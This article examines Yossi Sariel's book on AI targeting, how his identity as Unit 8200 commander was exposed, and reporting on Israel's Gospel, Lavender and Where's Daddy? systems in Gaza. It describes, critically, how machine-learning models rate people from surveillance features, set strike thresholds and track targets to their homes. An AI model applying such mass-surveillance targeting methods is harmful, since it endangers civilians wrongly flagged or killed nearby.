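# "The Human-Machine Team", the naming of Yossi Sariel, and the dispute over AI targeting in Gaza

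## How the author of "The Human-Machine Team" was named

*The Human-Machine Team* is a book about artificial intelligence in military and intelligence work. It went on sale on Amazon in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Its author was Yossi Sariel, who in February of that year had taken command of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). In it, Sariel proposes that people and machine learning work together to produce military targets by the thousand.

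The British newspaper The Guardian printed Sariel's name on 5 April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza. Two days earlier, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine had published *‘Lavender’*, a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024). Six intelligence officers told him that an AI system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The author's post had been public since 2021.

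### Unit 8200 and its anonymous commanders

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence, which is information from phone calls, e-mails, radio and other electronic traffic. It belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate and has several thousand members, most of them conscripts between 18 and 21. In Zetter's interview *The Israeli Intelligence Community’s Long History of Targeted Killings*, the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman calls it the equivalent of the American NSA. According to JNS's *IDF Brig. Gen. ‘A’ takes command of elite Unit 8200*, the unit provides about 80% of the information that Israel's intelligence branches receive.

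The military keeps the name of Unit 8200's commander secret while he holds the post. The Jerusalem Post's *Unit 8200 commander resigns* says this is because the unit often deals in classified operations. Israel also has a military censor, and the secrecy binds the press. Sariel's name was a state secret, according to *Investigative Journalists, Not Arab Hackers, Exposed the Commander of Israel’s Intelligence Unit* (2024), from the fact-checking site Misbar. Journalists in Israel could not print it even while they argued over why the unit had failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people and began the war.

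The secrecy does not last for life, and several former commanders, including Sariel's predecessor, Asaf Kochan, now appear in public under their own names. But Israel National News notes that Sariel's predecessors stayed anonymous and Sariel did not. The military returned to the old practice immediately afterwards, and the public knows the next commander only as "A".

+972 Magazine publishes online in English, and Local Call is its Hebrew-language sister. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes their leaders as independent, left-leaning Israeli journalists. The two outlets had worked together before, on +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation of the bombing of Gaza. It partly covered the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends targets, mainly buildings and other structures, to a human analyst. Lavender deals with people. The officers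 say it rates them by how likely they are to be militants, while the military calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military denied using AI to create kill lists on the day Abraham's report came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024).

### The post before the name

The pen name revealed a rank and two initials. The Amazon blurb described the author as a winner of the Israel Defense Prize, an "expert analyst", one of the world's leading managers in artificial intelligence and, most tellingly, the "commander of an elite intelligence unit". Few brigadier generals in the Israeli military are likely to fit that description, so a reader who knew the intelligence corps would have had a short list of candidates.

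Amos Harel, the military affairs writer of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reduced the list to one on 1 October 2021. In the passages that Grunberg, in *Synergy*, copied from the article, Harel calls the author "Brig. Gen. Y., commander of Unit 8200" and treats the book as a precedent. Harel found it hard to recall another senior officer in recent decades who had published, while still serving, a book on the concepts and working methods of his own profession. That this one concerned artificial intelligence, and that anybody could buy it, made the case odder still. Harel did think that Y. had managed to write for a general reader without going into the details of intelligence work. Grunberg was more puzzled, and wondered why an officer in that position would want a general readership at all. (Vanity seemed a shallow answer, and perhaps the enemy knew all of it already.)

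From October 2021, Haaretz readers could know that the head of Unit 8200 had written the book. Harel left out his name, but it was also on the internet, in a place where few people would look. In 2021 an Israeli group called the Success Association published the official diary of the director general of the Ministry of Housing, which records a meeting with the "Commander of 8200 - Yossi Sariel".

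By the end of 2021, the diary and Harel's article together were enough to identify the author, with the initials Y.S. as a check. The diary was unrelated to the book, and the article was unrelated to the diary. No newspaper seems to have made the connection at the time, and an Israeli newspaper could not have printed the name.

Abraham's report of 3 April 2024 opens with the book. Its author, Abraham writes, is "a man who we confirmed to be the current commander" of Unit 8200. Like Harel, Abraham gave the author's post but withheld his name. His report added a second confirmation, two and a half years after the first, and established that the officer was still in command during the war. It also brought the book to a much larger public by setting its proposal for a machine that generates targets next to testimony about machines in use.

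Fortune (2024) reported on 4 April that the Lavender investigation had been published the day before. The military also issued its first denials on 3 April. The dispute over Lavender therefore began before anyone outside a small circle knew Sariel's name, and the officers' account does not depend on his being named.

### From an e-mail address to a name

The Guardian identified the book's author on 5 April through a simple mistake in the electronic edition, which included an e-mail address for readers. The address did not contain the author's name, but Misbar reports that the newspaper's journalists easily traced it to a Google account that did.

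An email address from a large provider is usually part of an account that carries whatever name its owner entered when signing up. The provider's other services use the same account, and some of them can show strangers that name or an identifying number, even if the owner publishes under a pen name. According to The New Republic's *Israeli Spy Chief Accidentally Blows Cover with Amazon Self-Publishing*, Sariel's account had a unique ID and links to map and calendar profiles. In addition to this digital trail, The Guardian had multiple sources confirm that Sariel was the author.

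Reports differ on which clue first led journalists to Sariel. The Daily Beast's *Top Israeli Spy Chief Accidentally Revealed His True Identity Online* says it was the account through which he sold the book on Amazon. Misbar's version is more likely, because the military's response referred to an address mentioned in the book. According to Misbar, the journalists followed information already available in the book and the account. A rumour that spread on social media in the following days, that an Arab hacker had unmasked the commander, was wrong.

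The military told The Guardian that the address was not Sariel's personal one and had been created specifically for matters related to the book. Later that day it gave Israeli media a longer statement, which Israel National News printed. The military said that the book was several years old and that the officer had never used the address personally. But it called the exposure of his details a "glitch" ("mistake" in Misbar's translation) and said it would look into it to prevent a repetition.

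The military's reply is compatible with The Guardian's finding, because an address that exists only for a book can still be linked to an account in the author's name. In these statements, the military also did not deny that the officer had written the book or that he commanded the unit. By calling the exposure of his personal details a glitch, it more or less conceded that the details were his.

More traces came out within the week. The Guardian reported that Sariel also had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Skype, and The Jerusalem Post adds that the Facebook account, since deleted, had shown his photograph. He had also edited the Hebrew Wikipedia under his real name. On 10 April the Israeli daily Israel Hayom reported that the commander had been leaving digital traces for years, and not only through the book. Among them was the 2021 ministry diary, in which a civil servant had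 written his name and post together, and which went online with both still in it. The diary is the most awkward of these traces for the official position because it came from neither the book nor any of Sariel's accounts.

Yossi Melman, who writes on Israel's intelligence services, called the affair a big embarrassment and thought it added to Sariel's personal responsibility for the unit's failure before 7 October. Yuval Elbashan, a law professor who had served in Unit 8200, was more troubled by the book than by the e-mail address. He told the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that it was hard to believe an officer had dared to publish on Amazon about a secret field in which he worked. The military rejected such criticism, saying that Sariel was a respected officer leading his unit in wartime and that attempts to portray his behaviour as reckless or irresponsible were baseless.

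Elbashan's complaint and the embarrassment over the account are separate matters, though the coverage tended to blur them. The account exposed one man's identity. Whether the book exposed anything secret is a different question, and Harel, who had read it in 2021, thought its author had safely avoided that problem.

Some reports that week also tied the book more closely to the war than the evidence allowed. The New Republic described it as a discussion of the AI systems the Israeli military was then using in Gaza, and Misbar wrote that Sariel had outlined systems such as Lavender and the Gospel in it. The passages Harel reported in 2021 describe a "targets machine" in general terms. The naming showed that the man who had argued for such a machine was running Unit 8200 during the war. That is a reason to read the book closely, but it is not evidence of how Lavender worked or how officers used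 it.

### Resignation and later posts

On 12 September 2024, five months after The Guardian's report, Sariel announced that he would resign, citing the failure to warn of the 7 October attack. In his resignation letter, which Fabian quotes at length in *‘I did not fulfill my mission’*, Sariel wrote that the unit had produced and passed on detailed information about Hamas's plans, but that this had not broken the assumptions of the unit and its partners. JNS reports that his successor took command about six months after Sariel submitted his resignation.

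The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed Sariel from reserve duty by telephone on 23 November 2025, and Sariel replied that he had not meant to continue in the reserves anyway, according to Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7*. The next day, the Washington Examiner's *IDF removes and censures officers over failures leading to Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reported that a member of the security cabinet had temporarily blocked Zamir's decisions. In 2026 Sariel joined the management of Decart, an AI company founded by two of his former subordinates, according to CTech's *Former Unit 8200 commander Yossi Sariel joins AI unicorn Decart*. That year he also became chief executive of Alma Labs, which Yeshiva World News' *EX-8200 CHIEF* describes as a developer of AI teaching platforms for middle schools.

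## What the book proposes

Sariel wrote *The Human-Machine Team*, published under the name Y.S (2021), during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington. He wrote it for the officers, managers and national leaders who would have to bring AI into their organisations. The book opens with the mass shooting of 27 October 2018, when Robert Bowers, who was on no watch list, killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Sariel imagines that a sensor had detected an unfamiliar phone in the compound, a camera had recognised Bowers in the car park, and software had linked his face to his firearms licence and his posts blaming Jews for helping migrants. The police would then have been warned in time. Sariel argues that no number of analysts could have built that profile, and that a machine alone could not have decided to investigate Bowers.

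### Learning in pairs

Sariel places himself between those who expect machines to replace humanity and those who see in AI only more mathematics and algorithms. He thinks that a machine can find patterns across thousands of variables, which no person can do, but that it has no feelings or ethics, does not understand context and cannot think "out of the box". Programs have beaten the champions at chess and Go, but people invented both games. He can imagine a machine setting out the options even on a question of war or peace, but people would have to choose.

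Sariel models the partnership between people and machines on havruta, the Jewish practice of studying texts in pairs, named after an Aramaic word for companionship. He retells a story from the Talmud about Rabbi Yohanan, who studied for years with a former gang leader, Reish Lakish. Whenever Yohanan had a new idea, Reish Lakish gave him 24 reasons why it was wrong. After Reish Lakish died, the best student in the academy took his place and gave Yohanan 24 reasons why he was right. Yohanan said he wanted to die, because agreement taught him nothing. Sariel wants people and machines to exchange ideas as Yohanan and Reish Lakish did, until they reach conclusions that neither could reach alone, a result he calls "super-cognition".

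By the story's standard, an analyst who accepts whatever the machine suggests is the agreeable student and adds nothing. Sariel does not apply this standard to military targets, though it would have given him a good argument for slow and sceptical checking. He also bases the human role in the team on what machines cannot do, and hardly at all on the need for someone to be accountable for a death. That role would therefore shrink if machines became better at judging context.

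### Launchers among civilians

In the third chapter, Sariel applies the idea to war. He writes that Israel's recent campaigns had ended without clear victories and with a feeling of missed opportunity. His main example is Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement, which fired more than 4,000 rockets at Israel in 33 days in 2006. By the time he wrote, it had more than 100,000 rockets and planned to fire thousands a day. Hezbollah keeps its fighters and launchers in towns and villages, so the Israeli military would have to find tens of thousands of launchers among homes and hit them without harming "countless innocent civilians".

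Sariel proposes "targets in context", which come with current information on whether enemy fighters are present and when a strike would spare civilians. He asks the reader to imagine having 80,000 relevant targets before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it, each of which the military could strike at the right time and with the least possible collateral damage.

This argument is humanitarian as well as military, and it deserves to be taken seriously. An army that knows where a launcher is and who is near it can wait to strike until a family has left the building. Without that information, it has to leave the launcher alone or strike without knowing what or whom it will hit.

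The large numbers, however, come from Sariel's theory of victory, which is that an enemy will want to stop fighting if each day of war leaves him worse off than the day before. A list compiled in peacetime cannot achieve this, because within weeks or months nobody can be sure that the targets on it are still relevant, so new ones are needed every day. Wearing the enemy down requires more strikes, but waiting for the right moment limits their number. Sariel does not discuss what a commander should do when these aims conflict.

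### The human bottleneck

Sariel argues that human limits prevent a military from producing that many targets. Preparing 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators years, and once war began, no number of them could produce enough new targets each day. He says the bottleneck lies both in finding targets and in "decision-making to approve the targets". He adds two technical obstacles, the volume of data and the slow connection between the intelligence staff who identify a target and the forces that fire on it.

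Machine learning could plausibly speed up the search, since a program can compare millions of records while an analyst reads a few dozen. It is much less clear how it would speed up approval, unless people spend less time on each case or hand part of the judgement to the machine. Sariel writes only that a team of machines and investigators can "blast the bottleneck wide open" and make many decisions together.

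Sariel doesn't say how long a review should take, so his proposal is compatible with careful checking and with almost none. A rate of 1,500 targets a day is one every 58 seconds, day and night. If each review took an hour, 150 people working ten-hour shifts could keep up, and a large intelligence service could conceivably assign that many. If each took a minute, three people could review them all in a working day.

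### How the targets machine works

The "targets machine" is the first of three case studies in the chapter. Sariel describes it as a sequence of the usual machine-learning steps.

The process begins with data, including images, mobile phone data, phone contacts, social media connections, and information about the battlefield and the population. The more plentiful and varied the data, the better. Engineers then have to store and connect the data in a form that a machine can process. Sariel considers this the hardest part of the work, and blames bad data for many failed projects. He compares the process to Facebook's friend suggestions. The methods are similar, although a wrong suggestion on Facebook is harmless.

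The next part is the model, the set of rules the machine uses to turn data into a suggestion. It uses "features", which are measurable facts that may indicate a target. A model can use a few strong features from classified sources that tie information to a particular place, or hundreds or thousands of weak ones. Sariel's examples of weak features are sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months and frequently changing address. He recommends combining both approaches and building the model with a control group of targets that the military already knows to be real.

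None of these weak features means much alone. A neighbour or a cousin may share a chat group with a Hezbollah member, and war makes many civilians move. Sariel argues that the strength lies in quantity and variety. He is right in general that many weak signs can add up to good evidence, but only to the extent that they are independent of each other. A family that flees its home may change its address, phones and chat groups in the same week, and a model that treats these as separate signs would count one event three times.

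The examples also describe people, although the machine is supposed to find launchers. Sariel explains the connection in a later chapter. An analyst targeting an enemy marks a location first and then looks at the people there, while an analyst trying to stop a terrorist attack often starts with a person and then tries to locate him.

In training, engineers repeatedly run the model on the data and correct it, for instance if it gives too much weight to patterns in pictures. In evaluation, they test it on new data. They then tune it by giving more weight to features that did well in the test. (Sariel uses the word "hyperparameter" here, which normally means a setting that engineers choose before training, such as the size of the model.) Once engineers have adjusted the model in response to the test, the test data are no longer new to it, so an unbiased estimate of its errors would need a further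 set of unseen cases. Sariel's account goes straight from tuning to using the machine, without this step.

The last step is prediction. Sariel takes his definition from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who use the word to mean filling in missing information using the information one has. Prediction in this sense has little to do with the future here. The machine learns what is known about Hezbollah and Lebanon and suggests other places where launchers may be.

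Sariel himself raises a serious objection to his proposals. Machine learning needs thousands of past examples, but every war is unique, and the enemy will change his behaviour and try to deceive the machine. He answers that the data are not unique even if the war is, so engineers should build models from data on the present conflict rather than from the character of earlier wars. This only partly solves the problem, because fighters who learn that frequent changes of phone attract attention can stop changing them, and civilians under bombardment behave differently from civilians in peacetime.

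### What a "70% or 80% match" would mean

Sariel writes in his discussion of evaluation that results never fit the model completely and that "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough". He does not define "match", and the interpretation of these percentages depends heavily on what it means.

If he meant precision, the share of places marked by the machine that really are targets, 20% to 30% of its suggestions would be wrong. Before any human checking, that would be 300 to 450 of the 1,500 new targets a day, and 16,000 to 24,000 of the 80,000 he imagines before the war.

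He may have meant that the machine should find 70% or 80% of the launchers in the control group. That figure would not measure false alarms, because a machine that marked every building in Lebanon would find all the launchers.

Or he may have meant that the machine should classify 70% or 80% of all places correctly, which could be disastrous even though it sounds reassuring. Suppose a hypothetical district has 100,000 buildings, 1,000 of which conceal launchers, and the machine correctly classifies 80% of the buildings with launchers and 80% of those without. It would mark 800 of the real hiding places, but also 19,800 of the 99,000 buildings without launchers, so only about 4% of its suggestions would be correct.

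The book is loosely edited, with queries such as "city?" still in its footnotes, so it would be unfair to read too much into one word. The remark also concerns when a model is good enough to develop further. Sariel does not propose bombing everything that scores 70%, but he names no stricter standard for a strike anywhere else in the book.

### Ethics, error and the human check

Sariel's main statement on responsibility is brief. He writes that the human-machine team "helps monitor ethical issues", and that its decisions are therefore "mutual decisions" that result from learning together, not decisions by a machine. He does not explain which prevails if the analyst and the machine disagree, or who is responsible for a mistake.

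Near the end of the fourth chapter, Sariel asks whether "we" are going to take human lives on the basis of AI, and whether a military should attack a target with people in it just because machine learning chose the time and place. The chapter ends with his call for legal and ethical consideration. The next chapter is about FAST (foundations, acceleration and singularity time), his programme for introducing AI.

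The sixth chapter returns to law and ethics as one step in an account of American AI policy. Sariel warns that AI could undermine freedom without a system of laws, and observes that Google knows far more about people than Stalin ever did. He also worries that China and Russia might agree to common rules and then ignore them. He sets no limit on targeting errors in this discussion, and no procedure for reviewing a target.

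Two proposals in the later chapters are relevant to targeting errors, although neither mentions targets. Intelligence analysts traditionally cross-check a piece of information by looking for separate information that supports it. Sariel expects machines to take over more than half of that work within a few years. Cross-checking is one of the main protections against false leads, so a military that followed this advice could have one machine suggesting a target and another confirming it, perhaps from the same data. He also admires American leaders for accepting small, early failures in AI projects, and wants every organisation to have three or four AI experiments running at any time. He does not consider how this advice, which is sensible for most software, would apply to a system whose failures could kill people.

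The clearest human check in the book comes in the second case study, on lone attackers. In October 2015 Israel suffered a wave of stabbings and car-rammings by people who belonged to no organisation and sometimes decided to attack only that day. Intelligence agencies had no plot to uncover. Sariel describes a division of work in four steps:

1. People set the limits and supply examples of the characteristics of past attackers.
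2. People and machines together work out the characteristics of potential attackers.
3. The machine searches the data and names specific suspects.
4. People check those suspects and decide how to act.

He credits this method with helping to prevent tens of attacks every month. This is the book's most concrete operational result, but it is hard to assess because he does not explain how anyone counted prevented attacks or how many harmless people the machine flagged. The method suits its purpose better than it would suit air strikes, because officers can question a suspect and release him if the machine was wrong.

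### Data companies and Microsoft's cloud

A system like this needs to hold almost everything about almost everyone. Sariel gives an example of a question an analyst should be able to ask: who spoke to someone in Iran, lives within 100 metres of a suspicious place, was driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night? No single source can answer it, and the agency must already have collected phone records, locations and images on people it had no particular interest in at the time.

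He thought military servers were too small for that, and that only companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft had large enough clouds. He wanted security organisations to get 80% of their products and capabilities from outside, up from about 20%. He argued that governments should have the same kind of relationship with the big data companies as the United States has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. But he also asked how an agency could put its secrets in a commercial cloud and feel secure.

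Sariel began putting the idea into practice within a year of taking command of Unit 8200. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle and won his support for giving the unit a separate, customised area of Azure, the company's cloud, according to an August 2025 Guardian investigation available as AURDIP's *‘A million calls an hour’*. According to The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers*, the system began work in 2022 and let officers play back Palestinians' phone calls on a massive scale from data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland. Israel National News reports that officers said they had used it to plan air strikes and justify detentions.

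Microsoft disputed its part in this, saying that Nadella had attended the meeting only briefly and had not known what kind of data the unit would store, and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. On 15 August 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms of service prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

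On 25 September, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes The Guardian's report at length.

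Smith's statement is good evidence that the unit used the storage and the AI services, because Microsoft was admitting something against its own interest. It doesn't show what the stored files contained or whether they led to air strikes, because Microsoft examined its own invoices, documents and messages and did not open its customer's data.

The practical damage to the unit may have been limited. It lost tools for large-scale data processing and AI analysis, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), but Microsoft remained a key supplier to the Israeli military. The unit had apparently moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

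Still, the episode exposes a weakness in Sariel's comparison with Lockheed Martin. He describes that company as essentially part of the American security system, whereas a cloud provider has customers and employees all over the world and can enforce its terms of service by shutting off services. Sariel worried about keeping secrets in such a cloud, but not about losing access to it.

### Reliance on technology before 7 October

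The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 brought criticism of the unit's confidence in data. The Guardian's April 2024 article, quoted in Boing Boing's *UK media exposes name of Yossi Sariel, Israeli intelligence chief* (2024), described his command as "mired in controversy" because the unit had built a vast apparatus to watch the Palestinian territories but had not prevented the attack. According to a summary of the same article by GBHackers, a cybersecurity news site, critics blamed "technological hubris" and said that it had compromised intelligence gathering.

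Parts of the book fit the complaint well. Sariel urges intelligence officers to treat their data as people treat Google, assuming that it probably already contains the answer to almost any question and that an analyst who can't find the answer has asked the wrong question. He regrets that agencies still put so much effort into gaining new access to secrets, because he thinks the advantage will go to whoever makes the best use of information already available. An agency that followed this advice might well neglect older methods. But he wrote the book before he commanded Unit 8200, so it cannot show how the unit divided its efforts in the two and a half years before the attack.

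Sariel's resignation letter is a partial reply. In it, he claimed that the unit's detailed information about Hamas's plans had failed to break existing assumptions. If he is right, the collection worked and the failure was in judgement, which his book assigns to people.

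## What intelligence officers said about the Gospel and Lavender, and how the military answered

Most of what the public knows about how the Israeli military used the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza comes from intelligence officers who have not given their names. Seven current and former members of the intelligence community spoke to +972 Magazine for its November 2023 investigation, and six officers spoke to Abraham for the report on Lavender. All six had served in the current war and had worked with AI-generated targets themselves, whereas some of the seven were describing earlier wars. (The two groups may overlap, so they do not necessarily make thirteen witnesses.)

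The officers have a practical reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without the government's approval is a crime in Israel, according to The Washington Post, which published its own investigation in December 2024. But readers cannot check who the officers are or what they were able to see, so it matters how many of them support each claim and whether other reporters later heard the same from other people. The Guardian's report on Lavender is not separate confirmation because, as The Conversation points out, it relied on the same sources as Abraham's.

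### The Gospel and its hundred targets a day

The officers and the military agree that the Gospel combines data from many separate collections to make suggestions to analysts. The Washington Post reported that it draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms, including one that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. +972's sources add that the Gospel also recommends bombing private homes to target the suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad who live there, including junior ones.

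The best-known figure for the system's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as the military's chief of staff. He said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based targeting directorate produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021. In a longer version of the quotation, printed in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, he adds that the military attacked half of them.

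Kochavi's two figures probably don't measure the same thing. By +972's count, Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 51 days in 2014. At 50 a year, compiling that list would have taken a century, so his figure of 50 must describe something narrower, perhaps the new targets added in a quiet year. War also exposes targets that nobody could find in peacetime. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), describes how aircraft and tanks recorded rocket launches and fighters' movements during the 2021 war, which gave the military several hundred new targets within days.

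The figures for 2021 also disagree. Israel struck about 1,500 targets in 11 days, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) attributes roughly 200 of them to the Gospel. The Washington Post, citing a talk by a Unit 8200 commander, attributes 450 to data science in general. If Kochavi's rate held for all 11 days, the directorate would have produced 1,100 targets and the military would have attacked 550. By any of these figures, most of the targets struck in 2021 came from other sources.

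The phrase "mass assassination factory" comes from one former intelligence officer, who told +972 that the system put quantity before quality, and that a person would look at each target but need not spend much time on it. A second source, who had worked in the targeting directorate, also compared it to a factory. The source said staff there worked from a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

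The military first emphasised the Gospel's speed and later emphasised human checking. On 2 November 2023 it announced that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and quoted a senior intelligence official who promised great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. In June 2024, after the Lavender report, the IDF (2024) said in a statement on its data technologies that neither system can "select or generate targets on their own". It said an analyst has to examine the basis of each suggestion from the Gospel and decide whether the object is a military one. Both descriptions can be true if the first refers to people and software working together. Israeli academics cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) support the later version, saying that the tools are a preliminary step and that some of their suggestions fail at a later stage.

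### How Lavender rated people

According to the officers, Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned the characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

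B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors kept shouting for more. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the machine began to suggest police officers and civil defence workers.

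Some of the pressure may have come from the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) relays the article's account of a cabinet discussion two days into the bombing. In that account, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the military had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. This exchange would help explain the demand for more targets, but it does not show who decided to lower Lavender's threshold.

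The military denies that Lavender rates anybody. In its April 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. In the June statement, which it last updated in October 2026, the military takes the same position and adds that a person's presence in the database is not enough to identify him as a terrorist.

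Later reporting partly supports each side. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews, cites 16 soldiers and officials on Israel's databases of suspected militants. The databases, including one code-named Lavender, list phone numbers and home addresses. But three people told The Washington Post that Lavender gives each person a score. Any of the three weak features that Sariel's book gives as examples could raise the score, as could being named in Hamas's files. The two accounts are compatible, since a database can hold both scores and addresses.

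In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described the kind of prediction that the military said a year later it did not use. He spoke about a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his team ranks the results and sets a threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Abraham, who obtained the footage and slides, does not quote him calling the machine Lavender.

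### What 90% of 37,000 would mean

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that it was right about Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Abraham does not say how many officers described this check.

If the same 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Sampling error alone makes this figure uncertain. If the sample had 300 people, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number wrongly marked could range from roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

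A more serious doubt is whether the sample resembled the final list. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the staff drew the sample from 20,000 people with high ratings, 95% of whom were militants. Officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, only 80% of whom were militants. The full list would wrongly include 1,000 + 3,400 = 4,400 people. Those added later would be four times as likely to be wrongly listed as those on the original list, but the sample would not show this because it was drawn before they were added.

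The 90% also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed its police, is a wider category than membership of its military wing. One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. He worried that this trained Lavender to pick out people who communicate as civilians do. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked as correct some of the mistakes he was worried about.

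The reported accuracy can be roughly checked against Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership, which +972's earlier investigation gave as about 30,000. A list of 37,000 that was 90% correct would contain 33,300 militants, more than the whole estimate. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, and such estimates are imprecise, but the list would then have to include practically every militant in Gaza. It seems at least as likely that the definition of a militant was broad or that the error rate at the peak was above 10%. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

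The 3,700 is not a count of deaths, because the military did not attack everybody on the list and a strike on a home could miss the person it was meant for. The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E. said it stopped after the first week or two, which would put much of it before the army approved Lavender for wide use. Another source said the tracking of everyone marked by Lavender began only some weeks into the war. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours, who died whether or not Lavender had identified the target correctly, and people who were carrying a militant's phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

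### Training without rejected targets

JINSA's report is full of praise for Israel's technology in the 2021 war, but it mentions that the military had no data to teach its algorithms what is *not* a target. Analysts had examined many possible targets over the years and rejected some, but nobody had kept the records.

Rejected cases are valuable because they resemble real targets. A machine trained only on real rocket launchers can learn what launchers have in common, but not which of those signs also occur at a farm or a building site. Engineers can use random places as negative examples instead, but these teach the machine to distinguish a launcher from an ordinary street, which is easy, and do little to help it distinguish a launcher from something that looks like one. The missing records also make testing harder, since engineers need known non-targets to measure how often the machine raises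 a false alarm. OPB reports that this gap may bias the system.

JINSA was writing about launchers and command posts in 2021, so its finding applies more directly to the Gospel than to Lavender. The military may have started keeping such records afterwards, but the June 2024 statement does not mention them.

### Where's Daddy? and the bombing of homes

Abraham's sources said that once Lavender had marked someone, the military could find him most easily at home, because the surveillance system could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. Several programs, including Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious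 decision for someone at his level to make. Another officer, A., said that if a house held one militant and ten other people, the ten were usually women and children.

Kingsley describes a similar method without naming the program. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address, and when the two roughly matched, it flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to determine whether they had found a wanted man. Abraham's account of the tracking doesn't include this step, and different units may well have worked differently.

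The military told The Guardian that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, including in residential buildings. Abraham's six sources partly agreed, but said that the military routinely bombed suspected militants in houses where no military activity was taking place. The denial is narrower than the accusation, since a military could have no policy of killing tens of thousands of people at home and still usually strike its targets there. The military did not discuss the Where's Daddy? system in its April reply or its June statement.

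Three of the officers said that the military used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones. It would leave a junior militant alone if he lived in a high-rise, because killing him there would have required a more precise weapon, but it would bring down a house of a few floors with everyone in it. The military replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that aircraft systems make them accurate by calculating when to release them, and that "the clear majority" of its munitions were guided. Two officers cited by Kingsley gave another reason for using unguided bombs. They said that by November 2023 the air force had dropped so many one-ton bombs that it was running short of guidance kits.

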